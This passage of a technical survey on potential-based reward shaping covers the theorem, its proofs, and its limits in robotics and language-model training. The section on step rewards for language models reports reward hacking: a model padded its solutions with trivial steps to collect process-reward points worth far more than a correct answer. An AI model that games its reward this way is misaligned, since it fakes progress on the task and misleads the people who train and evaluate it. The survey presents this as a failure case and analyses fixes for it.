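Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared the two kinds of bonus in training. Their agent had to reach the opposite corner of a 9-by-9 grid through the only gap in a wall or, in another task, in a line of lava. It trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for 3 million steps per run. Both bonuses used the straight-line distance to the goal, but the one-way bonus only rewarded getting closer, while the potential-based bonus also penalized moving away. None of the 20 runs with the one-way bonus learned its task. With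 the potential-based bonus, all 10 runs learned to get past the wall and 7 of 10 learned to get past the lava.

The agents with the one-way bonus moved in loops. Going back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 points. An agent two cells from the goal can collect about 1.9 points after discounting by doing this until time runs out, compared with about 1.2 for finishing. The optimal policy under the one-way bonus was therefore wrong, and longer training would not have helped.

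### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. The designer chooses a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy is then optimal under the shaped reward exactly when it is optimal under the original one. In the bicycle example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9.

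The proof adds up the extra rewards along an episode. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If the episode never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If it does end, designers usually set the potential of every final state to 0. (The bicycle example can use 9 because it has no discounting and only one final state.) Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode began. The agent can't influence that, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen points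 out that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

The same argument works from any state mid-episode. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the differences between their values don't change. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) states this in terms of advantages, which are the same with and without shaping under any policy.

Klassen's slides also give a proof based on the Bellman equation, which the optimal action values Q* satisfy:

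Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward r + F, so its solution is Q* − Φ. The highest-valued action in each state is the same as before.

With discounting, a loop of L steps that starts and ends at s adds (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s) in shaping reward, which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore objects to the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. The theorem still rules out a net gain from looping. If Φ(s) = −1 and γ = 0.99, a six-step loop earns about 0.06 points, but it also delays the remaining 1 point of shaping reward, reducing its value to about 0.94, so the total is 1 with or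 without the loop.

### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. An extra reward that is not potential-based leads to the wrong policy for some combination of environment and task reward. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates the strong form of this result, in which, for such a combination, no policy that is optimal under the shaped reward is optimal for the task.

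Suppose two routes lead from the same state to the end of an episode. The task itself pays 0 points for route A and 1 point for route B, while the shaping term adds 3 points to A and 1 point to B. B is the better route for the task, but A scores higher under the shaped reward, with 3 points to B's 2.

An extra reward that is safe in every environment must therefore add up to the same discounted total along every route from a given state to the end. Call that total −Φ(s). A step to s′ followed by any route from there also has to give this total, so

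F + γ × (−Φ(s′)) = −Φ(s)

Rearranging gives F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so only potential-based terms qualify. Parr's simpler test for the undiscounted case is that the extra rewards must sum to zero around every closed loop.

The theorem allows one other kind of change, a positive linear transformation of the reward, such as doubling every score. It also does not rule out terms that are safe in a particular environment but not in all environments, such as the simple bicycle bonus at γ = 0.99. A designer who relies on such a term has to recheck it whenever the environment, the discount or the task reward changes.

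### Why most penalties fail the test

A penalty for each action fails Parr's test. A robot that loses 0.01 points per step and walks in a circle ends up where it started with fewer points. The energy penalty in Mountain Car also fails, because a car that drives partway up a slope and comes back to rest at the bottom has lost points for the force it applied.

A language model never returns to an earlier state, because the state is the text so far and the text only grows. There are no loops to check, so the argument is slightly different. Without discounting, a penalty of 0.0001 per token matches a difference of potentials until the last token, with Φ equal to −0.0001 times the number of tokens. The match fails at the last token because every finished answer must have a potential of 0. The designer would have to return the whole penalty with that token, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would lose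 0.2 points along the way and regain 0.2 when it finished. A penalty per tool call would have to be returned in the same way. A penalty for wrong answers also fails, because it scores some finished answers lower than others.

With some penalties, the agent can regain the points it loses. In Parr's example, an agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the potential is minus the pole's angle from the vertical. Without discounting, the agent loses 0.1 points if it lets the pole tip by 0.1 radians and regains them when it straightens the pole. If the designer penalizes only crashes, all other states seem equally good to the agent until it has learned which ones lead to a crash. With the potential, it loses points as soon as the pole starts to tip.

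A robot heading for a target could lose 1 point for every metre it moved away and gain 1 point for every metre it came back. If it went 5 metres in the wrong direction and returned, it would lose 5 points and then regain them. An energy penalty would instead subtract points in both directions.

The refund also prevents the term from creating a lasting preference for short solutions. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 500 tokens or 5,000, and a correct answer earns 1 point. With an ordinary penalty of 0.0001 per token, the short answer scores 0.95 and the long one 0.5. With the refundable version, both score 1. No choice of Φ can separate them, because they tied before shaping and potential-based terms preserve ties as well as rankings. If γ is below 1, the task reward already favours quick success, but shaping can't strengthen that preference.

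One kind of step penalty does pass the test. Khabibullaev and Dandekar analyse the effect of adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. With a constant of 1 and γ = 0.99, this subtracts an extra 0.01 points at each ordinary step and an extra 1 point at the last. An episode that finishes in one step loses 1 point. In an episode of 100 steps, the first 99 penalties are worth 0.63 after discounting and the last is worth 0.37, so the total is again 1. Slow episodes therefore lose no more than fast ones, because finishing later discounts the final penalty by exactly enough to offset the extra steps.

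A potential can also depend on the action, for example by including a separate penalty for calling a tool. Shaping then shifts the values of different actions in the same state by different amounts. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the agent might not follow the original best policy unless it adds Φ(s, a) back to its value estimates when it chooses an action. This correction cancels the penalty's effect on that choice.

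A designer who wants short answers therefore has to change the objective, and the size of the penalty determines how much accuracy the best policy gives up for brevity. With a penalty of 0.0001 points per token, an extra 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. If checking its work took a model 1,000 tokens and raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%, the best policy under this reward would skip the check. That optimum is wrong only if the designer would rather have the extra accuracy than the shorter answer.

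### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

If shaping doesn't change which policies are best, it can only affect how training finds them. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) makes this precise for tabular Q-learning by comparing two learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts with estimates Q₀(s, a), while the other receives no shaping reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

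Each update is proportional to an error, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The different starting table adds γΦ(s′) to the next state's discounted estimate and Φ(s) to the current one, which changes the error by the same amount. The first updates are therefore equal, and the tables still differ by Φ(s) afterwards. The same reasoning applies to every later update.

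For example, suppose the bicycle moves from a position with potential 3 to one with potential 6, with γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The shaped learner starts with estimates of 0. It receives the reward of −1 plus a shaping term of 6 − 3 = 3, for a total of 2, so its estimate rises by 1, from 0 to 1. The unshaped learner starts with estimates equal to the potentials, 3 and 6. Its target is −1 + 6 = 5, so its estimate also rises by 1, from 3 to 4.

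The two tables differ by the same amount for every action in a state, so the learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within that state. The most common rules do this, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, occasionally taking a random one instead, and choosing through a softmax. For problems small enough for a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting estimates directly and leaving the reward unchanged. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks or for policies that depend on the absolute level of the estimates.

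The result suggests a fix for the Q-learner that idles in the simplified Mountain Car because its estimate for idling never falls below 0. At γ = 0.99, a potential of 100 everywhere except at the flag has the same effect as starting every estimate at 100. The target for idling is then 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the estimate for idling falls whenever the agent tries it, and the agent switches to actions it has tried less often.

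This potential subtracts 1 point from every ordinary step and cancels the 100 points at the flag. A reward of 100 points for success and a penalty of 1 point per step are therefore the same objective at this discount, shifted by a constant, as long as running out of time doesn't count as a final state. Agents can still learn at different speeds under the two, as Sowerby and colleagues found with a similar pair of rewards.

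A badly chosen potential can also slow learning down, Wiewiora notes, because it can amount to starting the estimates too low.

The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which is the expected return from there under the best policy. With that potential, the best action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. A rough estimate can be used instead, since a designer who knew the exact values would not need to train the agent. Ng and colleagues tested this in a grid world where each step gave a reward of -1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected total reward for the remaining steps. In another grid, where the agent had to collect flags in order,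 the potential rose with each flag.

Policy-gradient methods have less to gain from potential-based shaping, because it shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant and leaves the exact gradient unchanged. In the two-parameter model of attempting or idling, the gradient on attempting remains −0.01 whatever the potential. Episodes in *PhysEDA* (2026), a framework for electronic design, always start from an empty layout, so the starting potential is a constant that the baseline absorbs.

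Shaping can improve the estimate of the gradient. PPO evaluates an action partly from the rewards that follow and partly from a second network's estimate of the return. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping changes these evaluations in the same way as adding Φ to the second network's estimates, the counterpart of Wiewiora's result. The match is only approximate in their experiments because their software also rescales rewards during training.

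On the lava task, they compared the straight-line potential with one based on the shortest path around obstacles. A straight line to the goal can lead into the lava, while the shortest path goes through the gap. Averaged over the course of training, agents succeeded 84% of the time with the shortest-path potential, 56% with no shaping and 45% with the straight-line potential. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was barely significant in these runs, but it was clearer when the agent could see less of the grid, where agents succeeded 79% of the time with the potential and 44% without shaping. Apart from a small effect of the time limit, all three rewards rank policies in the same order.

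## Where the potential-based guarantee stops helping

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged only under certain conditions, which a designer can violate without noticing. A policy that is optimal under the shaped reward may then be suboptimal under the original one. Even when the conditions hold, the agent may learn no faster than it would without shaping, or may fail to learn an optimal policy in the time available.

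### Where the episode stops

Over an episode of N steps, potential-based shaping adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the agent's actions often determine the final state s_N. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can change the best policy.

In his example, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 is one step from two exits. One exit gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The other gives 100 points and has a potential of 10.

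| Exit | Task reward | Potential | Shaped reward at γ = 0.99 | Shaped reward if both potentials are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Right | 100 | 10 | 109.9 | 100 |

The right exit is better for the task. But with shaping, the left exit scores 1,000γ and the right exit scores 100 + 10γ, so the left exit scores higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ sets the potential to 0 in whichever state the episode stops, so the shaping reward on the last step cancels whatever potential the agent has built up. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the potentials of the states just before the exits could differ just as much.

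The rule also applies to episodes that run out of time. Suppose a robot gains 1 point of potential for every metre it moves towards a target 10 metres away, and earns 5 points for arriving, with no discounting. If the designer resets the potential only at the target, a robot that arrives finishes with 5 points, while one that waits a metre short until time runs out keeps 9. Also resetting the potential at the time limit reduces the waiting robot's total to 0.

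Without discounting, all final states can also share a non-zero potential, since every episode gains the same amount. With discounting, even a shared potential adds more reward for some finishing times than for others. At γ = 0.99, a potential of 100 in every final state would add 99 points for quitting after one step and only 37 for finishing after 100 steps.

### Advice that turns back into a plain reward

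A designer often knows which actions look promising but can't express that knowledge as a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a method intended to accept any bonus for any action and still leave the best policy unchanged. It learns a potential Φ(s, a) during training by treating the negated bonus as a reward and estimating the return that would follow from each action in each state. The agent then receives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) as its shaping reward.

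Because this potential depends on the action, the agent has to add it back to its value estimates to correct them. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent should add the initial potential, so an agent whose potentials all started at zero could skip the correction. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* shows that the agent must add the current potential, which soon becomes nonzero and varies between actions.

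Once the estimates have settled, Φ(s, a) equals, on average, γΦ(s′, a′) minus the advice. The shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) therefore equals the advice on average, and the agent is again training on the task reward plus an ordinary bonus.

The researchers tested this on a grid of four cells, where the agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and a bad adviser gave it 1 point for each move away from the goal. From the cell next to the goal, finishing is worth 1 point. Repeatedly stepping away and back is worth about 1.10 points at the discount factor they used, γ = 0.3, because it earns a point of advice every second step. Over 50 runs, agents with dynamic advice did not settle on the best policy, even when the researchers raised the initial rate of random exploration from 10% to 50%.

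With the right correction, the agents found the best policy despite the bad advice. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Good advice keeps pushing Φ further below zero, so the value the agent adds back is lower than the one in its earlier shaping rewards. The difference penalizes the actions the adviser recommended.

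The researchers' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its value estimates Q from the task reward and learns Φ separately from the advice. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0, when the advice no longer has influence. PIES found the best policy in the small grid despite the bad advice. Good advice sped up learning only slightly there, but it helped more in a 20-by-20 grid and in a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart.

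In the small grid, the researchers faded out the bad advice over 5 episodes and the good advice over 50. They chose these rates based on the quality of the advice, which a designer may not know. PIES also needs enough training after the advice is gone, because its guarantee applies to the policy that learning eventually reaches.

A potential that changes during training can still be safe. If it depends only on the state, the sum of the shaping terms still telescopes as long as the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same value that was added when it arrived. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a learned model of answer length as a potential for training language models. It claims the standard guarantee only if the potential stays fixed while the policy trains and the shaping term uses the same discount as the return.

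### A harmless constant that decides whether the agent learns

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state doesn't change how the shaped reward ranks policies. But *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) found that the constant can determine whether an agent learns anything useful in a realistic amount of time.

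Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with the same estimate, Q₀, for every action. The threshold that Matignon and colleagues identified for ordinary step rewards applies to shaped rewards as well. When the agent first tries an action and receives a shaped reward of R′, the action's estimate rises if

R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if R′ is below that threshold. For the potential to guide the agent, moves to a higher potential have to land above the threshold and other moves below it.

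Even the ideal potential, the optimal value of each state, can fail to help when the agent's initial value estimates are too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko used this potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where the best moves therefore had a shaped reward of 0. Agents that started with estimates of 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. When estimates start at 1, they all fall at first, even for the best moves, and when they start at −1, the estimates for many poor moves rise along with those for the best moves.

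Designers can set the starting estimates directly in a table, but not easily in a neural network. Müller and Kudenko therefore shift the potential. Lowering it by b/(1 − γ) in every non-final state adds b to the reward for every ordinary step. If r is the usual reward per step, the shift that lines up the threshold is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

With a penalty of 1 point per step and starting estimates of 0, b is 1. Before the shift, a good move with a shaping bonus of 0.1 has a total reward of −0.9, so its estimate falls, as do the estimates for bad moves. The shift adds 1 to the good move's reward, making it +0.1, so its estimate rises.

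On a grid where only the goal gave a reward, agents learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched their starting estimates. With a penalty of 1 per step, the matching shift was again the only one that produced fast learning, but some of its five runs succeeded quickly and the others did not succeed within the training budget.

The failures come from the end of the episode. At γ = 0.95, a shift of b = 1 lowers the potentials by 20. Resetting the final potential to 0 then adds about 20 points on the last step, wherever the agent is. The shift adds the same total to every episode, but an agent that runs out of time in an arbitrary cell receives a large reward there, and in some runs the agent got stuck returning to such a cell.

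Müller and Kudenko also tested deep Q-networks, with ten runs per setting. In a version of Mountain Car with a penalty of 1 per step and the car's speed as the potential, only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably. A shift of 1, which cancels the step penalty, worked best. In the pole-balancing task, where each step earns 1 point, shifts of 0 or less led to faster learning than no shaping, while positive shifts led to very poor performance.

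Discounting causes a related problem when the potential changes gradually. At γ = 0.99, standing still in a state with a potential of 50 gives a shaping reward of −0.5 per step, and a move that raises the potential by less than about 0.5 still has a negative shaping reward. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an agent standing still at a distance of 50 instead receives 0.5 per step. As with the loops that Bahrpeyma describes, this brings no net gain, but an agent that hasn't yet learned the value of the states ahead may treat idling as a source of small, steady reward.

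### A running robot and the stationary car

Engineers who train a simulated robot usually have a reward that gives feedback at almost every step, so they have less need for shaping to reveal the goal. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. The basic reward gave points for matching the command and subtracted penalties for torque, jerky movement and several other things. The researchers compared it with two versions that also encouraged an upright body, a given height and symmetrical legs. One version added these terms directly, and the other added them as changes in a potential.

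All three versions reached similar performance over ten runs each. The potential-based version learned slightly faster, though the researchers considered the difference in speed marginal, and ended with a slightly higher score on the basic reward. Its results also varied much less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct terms and 2.025 for the basic reward alone.

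The potential-based version showed a larger benefit when the researchers varied the weights of the extra terms from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. It kept working across most of this range. When the terms were added directly to the reward with large weights, the robot gave up performance on the basic reward to satisfy them. Rewarding an upright torso did the most harm, because a runner's body naturally sways and leans into turns.

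Their shaping did not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. Discounting the potentials made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues used γ = 1 in the shaping term and 0.99 in the training algorithm. The shaping reward then splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The bracketed part is exact potential-based shaping, and the rest is a direct reward with a hundredth of the potential's weight. Even when the researchers multiplied the potential's weight by ten, this direct reward had a weight of only 0.1, while the tuned direct terms had weights of 1 to 5. So the objective barely changed, which probably explains much of the robustness.

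Robots trained on the basic reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this stance helped the robots avoid falling early in training and then persisted. Adding potential-based shaping corrected the stance and led to higher scores on the same basic reward, so the stance looks like a slightly suboptimal solution that training can get stuck in and that shaping helped the robots avoid.

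Potential-based shaping did little to stop the car in Continuous Mountain Car from learning not to move. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, 2019) trained an actor-critic algorithm on this task, with ten trials per method. In each trial, the car ended up either reaching the flag or sitting at the bottom of the valley.

| Shaping | Trials that reached the flag |
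|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 |
| Potential based on position | 2 of 10 |
| Look-ahead advice | 4 of 10 |
| Look-back advice | 10 of 10 |

The position potential rises as the car moves towards the flag, so it discourages the car from backing up the opposite hill first. It is also small, varying by only 1.8 points across the track, while an episode of random forces loses about 33 points to the energy penalty in Gym's version. The paper gives the penalty as a² per step, ten times Gym's. If that isn't a misprint, a climb that scores 90 in Gym's version would score 0, the same as idling, and the reward itself would be part of what makes the task hard.

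The other two methods use a potential that depends on the action. It is 1 when the engine pushes in the direction the car is already moving and 0 otherwise, which almost fully describes how to solve the task. Look-ahead advice adds the discounted potential of the next action and subtracts the potential of the current one. Look-back advice adds the potential of the current action and subtracts the potential of the previous one divided by the discount factor.

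Xiao and colleagues point out that look-ahead advice distorts the policy gradient unless the algorithm adds the current potential back. In REINFORCE, which learns from the full return of each episode, the complete correction cancels the advice, so the agent learns exactly as it would without advice. An actor-critic method can still benefit from the advice while its critic is inaccurate.

The perfect result for look-back advice may be partly due to an inaccuracy of this kind. An advised push earns a point at once, and the agent loses that point at the next step. The critic's only inputs are the car's position and velocity, which don't show exactly how the agent just pushed, so it can only predict an average deduction. Advised pushes then look better than they are, and the advice works partly as an ordinary bonus, which the theorem would not cover.

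### Repaying a bonus at the end

When rewards are very rare, designers often add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. An agent can learn to pursue the bonus instead of the task, so several methods subtract it later. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of keeping the bonus from changing which policy is best. The tests use Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an untrained agent almost never scores. The three methods are PIES; potential-based intrinsic motivation, which adds the bonus during the episode and subtracts all of it on the last step; and generalized reward matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to subtract it.

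None of the three methods did better than the unprotected exploration bonus, even though all of them preserve the best policy in theory. Bonuses are harder to cancel in long episodes because discounting shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a 1-point bonus after 1,000 steps requires subtracting about 23,000 points. A learning algorithm has to cope with that sudden loss long before it can benefit from the guarantee.

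Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change which action is best, and then just enough to prevent this. In Montezuma's Revenge, it outperformed both the other methods and the unadjusted bonus. ADOPS is consistent with the result that only potential-based terms are safe in every environment, because it uses the critics' estimates of future rewards to fit its adjustments to the particular environment. Its guarantee depends on those estimates being right, which they seldom are early in training.

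### Step rewards for language models

Developers can give a language model feedback before its final answer by training a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that simply adding up these scores can ruin training.

Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, trained with PPO on competition mathematics, began at 24.9% accuracy and reached 30.6% with a reward for correct answers alone. When step scores from a process reward model were added, accuracy had fallen to 11.2% by the end of the first pass through the training data. The model had learned to pad its solutions with tiny steps, some consisting of a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave these steps low but positive scores, and one padded solution collected 146 points, while a correct answer was worth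 5. An empty step earned 0.12 points, so 42 of them were worth more than a correct answer, which means this reward had the wrong optimum.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so steps above the threshold get no reward and steps below it are penalized. Adding steps can no longer raise the total, but a model can avoid penalties by writing fewer steps. *Delta* sets the final step's score to zero and rewards each earlier step with its own score minus the next step's. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score regardless of the solution's length.

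Accuracy was 30.3% with clip, 30.7% with delta and 31.4% with both. The fixes prevented the collapse, but they improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone. Across six models, combining them usually gave small improvements. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes later work that also identifies the summing of step scores as the problem. That work instead values a solution by its lowest future step score, which a model can't raise by adding needless steps.

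Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee. A true potential's shaping rewards add up to a total that depends only on the prompt, while delta's total depends on the first step, which the model writes. When a correct answer is worth 5 points, a first step that scores 0.2 higher offsets a 4-percentage-point drop in the chance of a correct answer.

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) measured how often such rewards rank solutions wrongly. They used VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with every line of reasoning labeled +1 or −1. For each question, they checked whether the correct solutions, and only those, shared the highest total score. The table gives each outcome as a share of all solutions.

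| Reward | Correct, top score | Correct, lower score | Wrong, top score | Wrong, lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step rewards | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The original reward misplaced 48% of solutions, and delta misplaced about 14%. Most of the original reward's errors were correct solutions that scored below the top, and some of these may have scored below only longer correct ones. Wrong solutions with a top score are more worrying. They made up about 30% of top-scoring solutions under the original reward and 21% under delta, but they were a larger share of all solutions under delta, at 13.5% against 3.2%.

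The two corrections, GRM and ADOPS, made no errors. In this setting, GRM subtracts a solution's average step reward from each of its steps, so the step rewards add up to zero and the total depends only on correctness. ADOPS raises correct solutions to the best available total where necessary and lowers any wrong solution whose total would match or exceed theirs.

Forbes and colleagues analysed existing solutions and did not train a model with any of these rewards. GRM's perfect ranking follows from arithmetic, because rewards that sum to zero can't change a total. The result confirms that the correction removes the incentive to pad, but it can't show whether the remaining step rewards help a model learn.

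Corrected step rewards can't help under GRPO if the algorithm uses only each answer's total reward. When every answer in a group fails, every corrected total is 0, so every advantage is 0, just as it would be without step rewards. Without discounting, a potential-based term also cancels, because all the answers in a group start from the same prompt.

An algorithm can avoid this by crediting individual steps or tokens, but credits that sum to zero then no longer guarantee a harmless update. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives the example of a two-token answer whose tokens receive credits of +1 and −1, so the update makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. When all answers in a group have the same outcome, such credits can change the model even though the outcome reward would not, and the change isn't guaranteed to raise the model's success rate.

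*Tev* (2026), a system for training agents on long tasks, gives up the guarantee by design. It rewards changes in a measure of progress that reaches 1 exactly when the task's checker accepts the result, and failed attempts keep the reward for the progress they made. Failed attempts can therefore score differently, which gives the agent something to learn from before its first success. Any successful attempt still scores higher than any failed one.

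That ordering applies to single attempts, not to averages. Suppose one policy always scores 0.9 without finishing, while another succeeds half the time, scoring 1, and scores 0.3 otherwise. The first averages 0.9 and the second 0.65, so training would favour the policy that never completes the task, at least until the agent finds one that succeeds more reliably.

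## Correctness gates

In the attempt model, the penalty makes attempts rarer because failures incur it too. With a correctness gate, an attempt costs c only when it succeeds, so the expected reward becomes

J = pq(R − c)

and its two gradients are

∂J/∂u = p(1 − p) · q(R − c)

∂J/∂v = p · q(1 − q)(R − c)

Both gradients are positive whenever c is below R, however rare success is. With the earlier numbers (p = 0.5, q = 0.01, R = 1 and c = 0.05), the gradient on attempting is 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.95, or about +0.0024, compared with −0.01 under the ungated penalty. The gradient on skill shrinks by only 5%.

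With the gated penalty, training follows the same path as it does with no penalty, at 95% of the speed. The path is the same because dividing one gradient by the other cancels R − c, so u + eᵘ − v − eᵛ stays constant in both cases. A run that needs about 150 updates to reach a 5% success rate without a penalty needs about 160 with a gated one.

The penalty c must stay below the success reward R. If c exceeds R, success scores less than failure, and the best policy is to fail. The gate also removes the penalty from failed episodes, so the policy has no incentive to keep c low when it fails or to give up on a hopeless task. A robot that can't reach its target may thrash at full power until time runs out.

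### Multiplying by correctness

For language models, the simplest gated reward is the one in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), where a correct answer of ℓ tokens scores 1 − γℓ and a wrong one scores 0. At γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of more than 10,000 tokens scores less than a wrong one. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, avoid this by limiting the size of the penalty:

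r = correct × [1 − α · σ((ℓ − μ)/s)]

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same prompt. The logistic function σ keeps the length term between 0 and 1, and α is at least 0 and less than 1, so every correct answer scores at least 1 − α and every wrong one scores 0. If a model could answer every prompt correctly, the best policy under this reward would always answer correctly.

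A real model still has to trade accuracy against length, but the gate changes how much accuracy extra tokens must add. Under the earlier penalty of 0.0001 per token, without a gate, 1,000 extra tokens had to raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. With a gate, going from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 reduces the reward for a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.8, so accuracy has to rise by more than an eighth of its current value. That is 10 percentage points on an easy problem the model solves 80% of the time, but only 1 point on a hard problem it solves 8% of the time.

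Arora and Zanette trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for 100 steps. Afterward, it used about half as many tokens on grade-school problems with similar accuracy, and 30% fewer on the MATH dataset with a 1% loss in accuracy. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, it used 16% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate. They did not train an ungated version.

A reward that measures length in standard deviations keeps pressing the model to shorten its answers even when they are already short and alike, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) tried to control a similar penalty by centring it on zero, so that the model could raise a group's total reward only by improving its accuracy. The model still gave up accuracy for shorter reasoning. Centring probably helped little because group-based training subtracts the group's mean anyway, and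 in a group where every answer is correct, centring changes nothing.

Designers gate penalties on tool calls in the same way. OTC-PO, from *Acting Less is Reasoning More* (2025), multiplies correctness by a score for using few calls. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), OTC-PO's reference point is the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt in the group, which drifts as the policy changes. One lucky guess without a search can set that reference to zero, and a correct answer that took two searches then looks wasteful. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC lost accuracy, by 14.2% in one case. However, the OTC results came from runs that allowed up to three calls per problem, while the *AdaTIR* runs allowed one, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven.

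### Gates that let part of the penalty through

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a partial gate. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, describe how it scales the lengths in a group from 0 for the shortest answer to 1 for the longest. Answers below 0.5 gain points and answers above it lose points, but a wrong answer can never score more than 0. As a formula, with

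b = 0.5 − (ℓ − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

a correct answer receives b and a wrong answer receives b or 0, whichever is lower.

If four wrong answers are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens long, they receive 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. Under GRPO, their advantages would be +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The partial gate stops the shortest wrong answer from scoring higher than the second shortest, but training still makes the longest one less likely. Because the midpoint falls as the answers get shorter, the pressure to shorten them continues.

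*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) does nearly the opposite of gating. Wrong answers receive the full length penalty, while the penalty on a correct answer is multiplied by the share of attempts that solve the problem, so a 10% solve rate cuts it to a tenth. As a safeguard, the penalty begins only in a buffer zone just below the maximum length. Once every answer in an all-fail group is too short to reach that zone, length no longer affects the group's rewards.

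### Waiting until the model succeeds often enough

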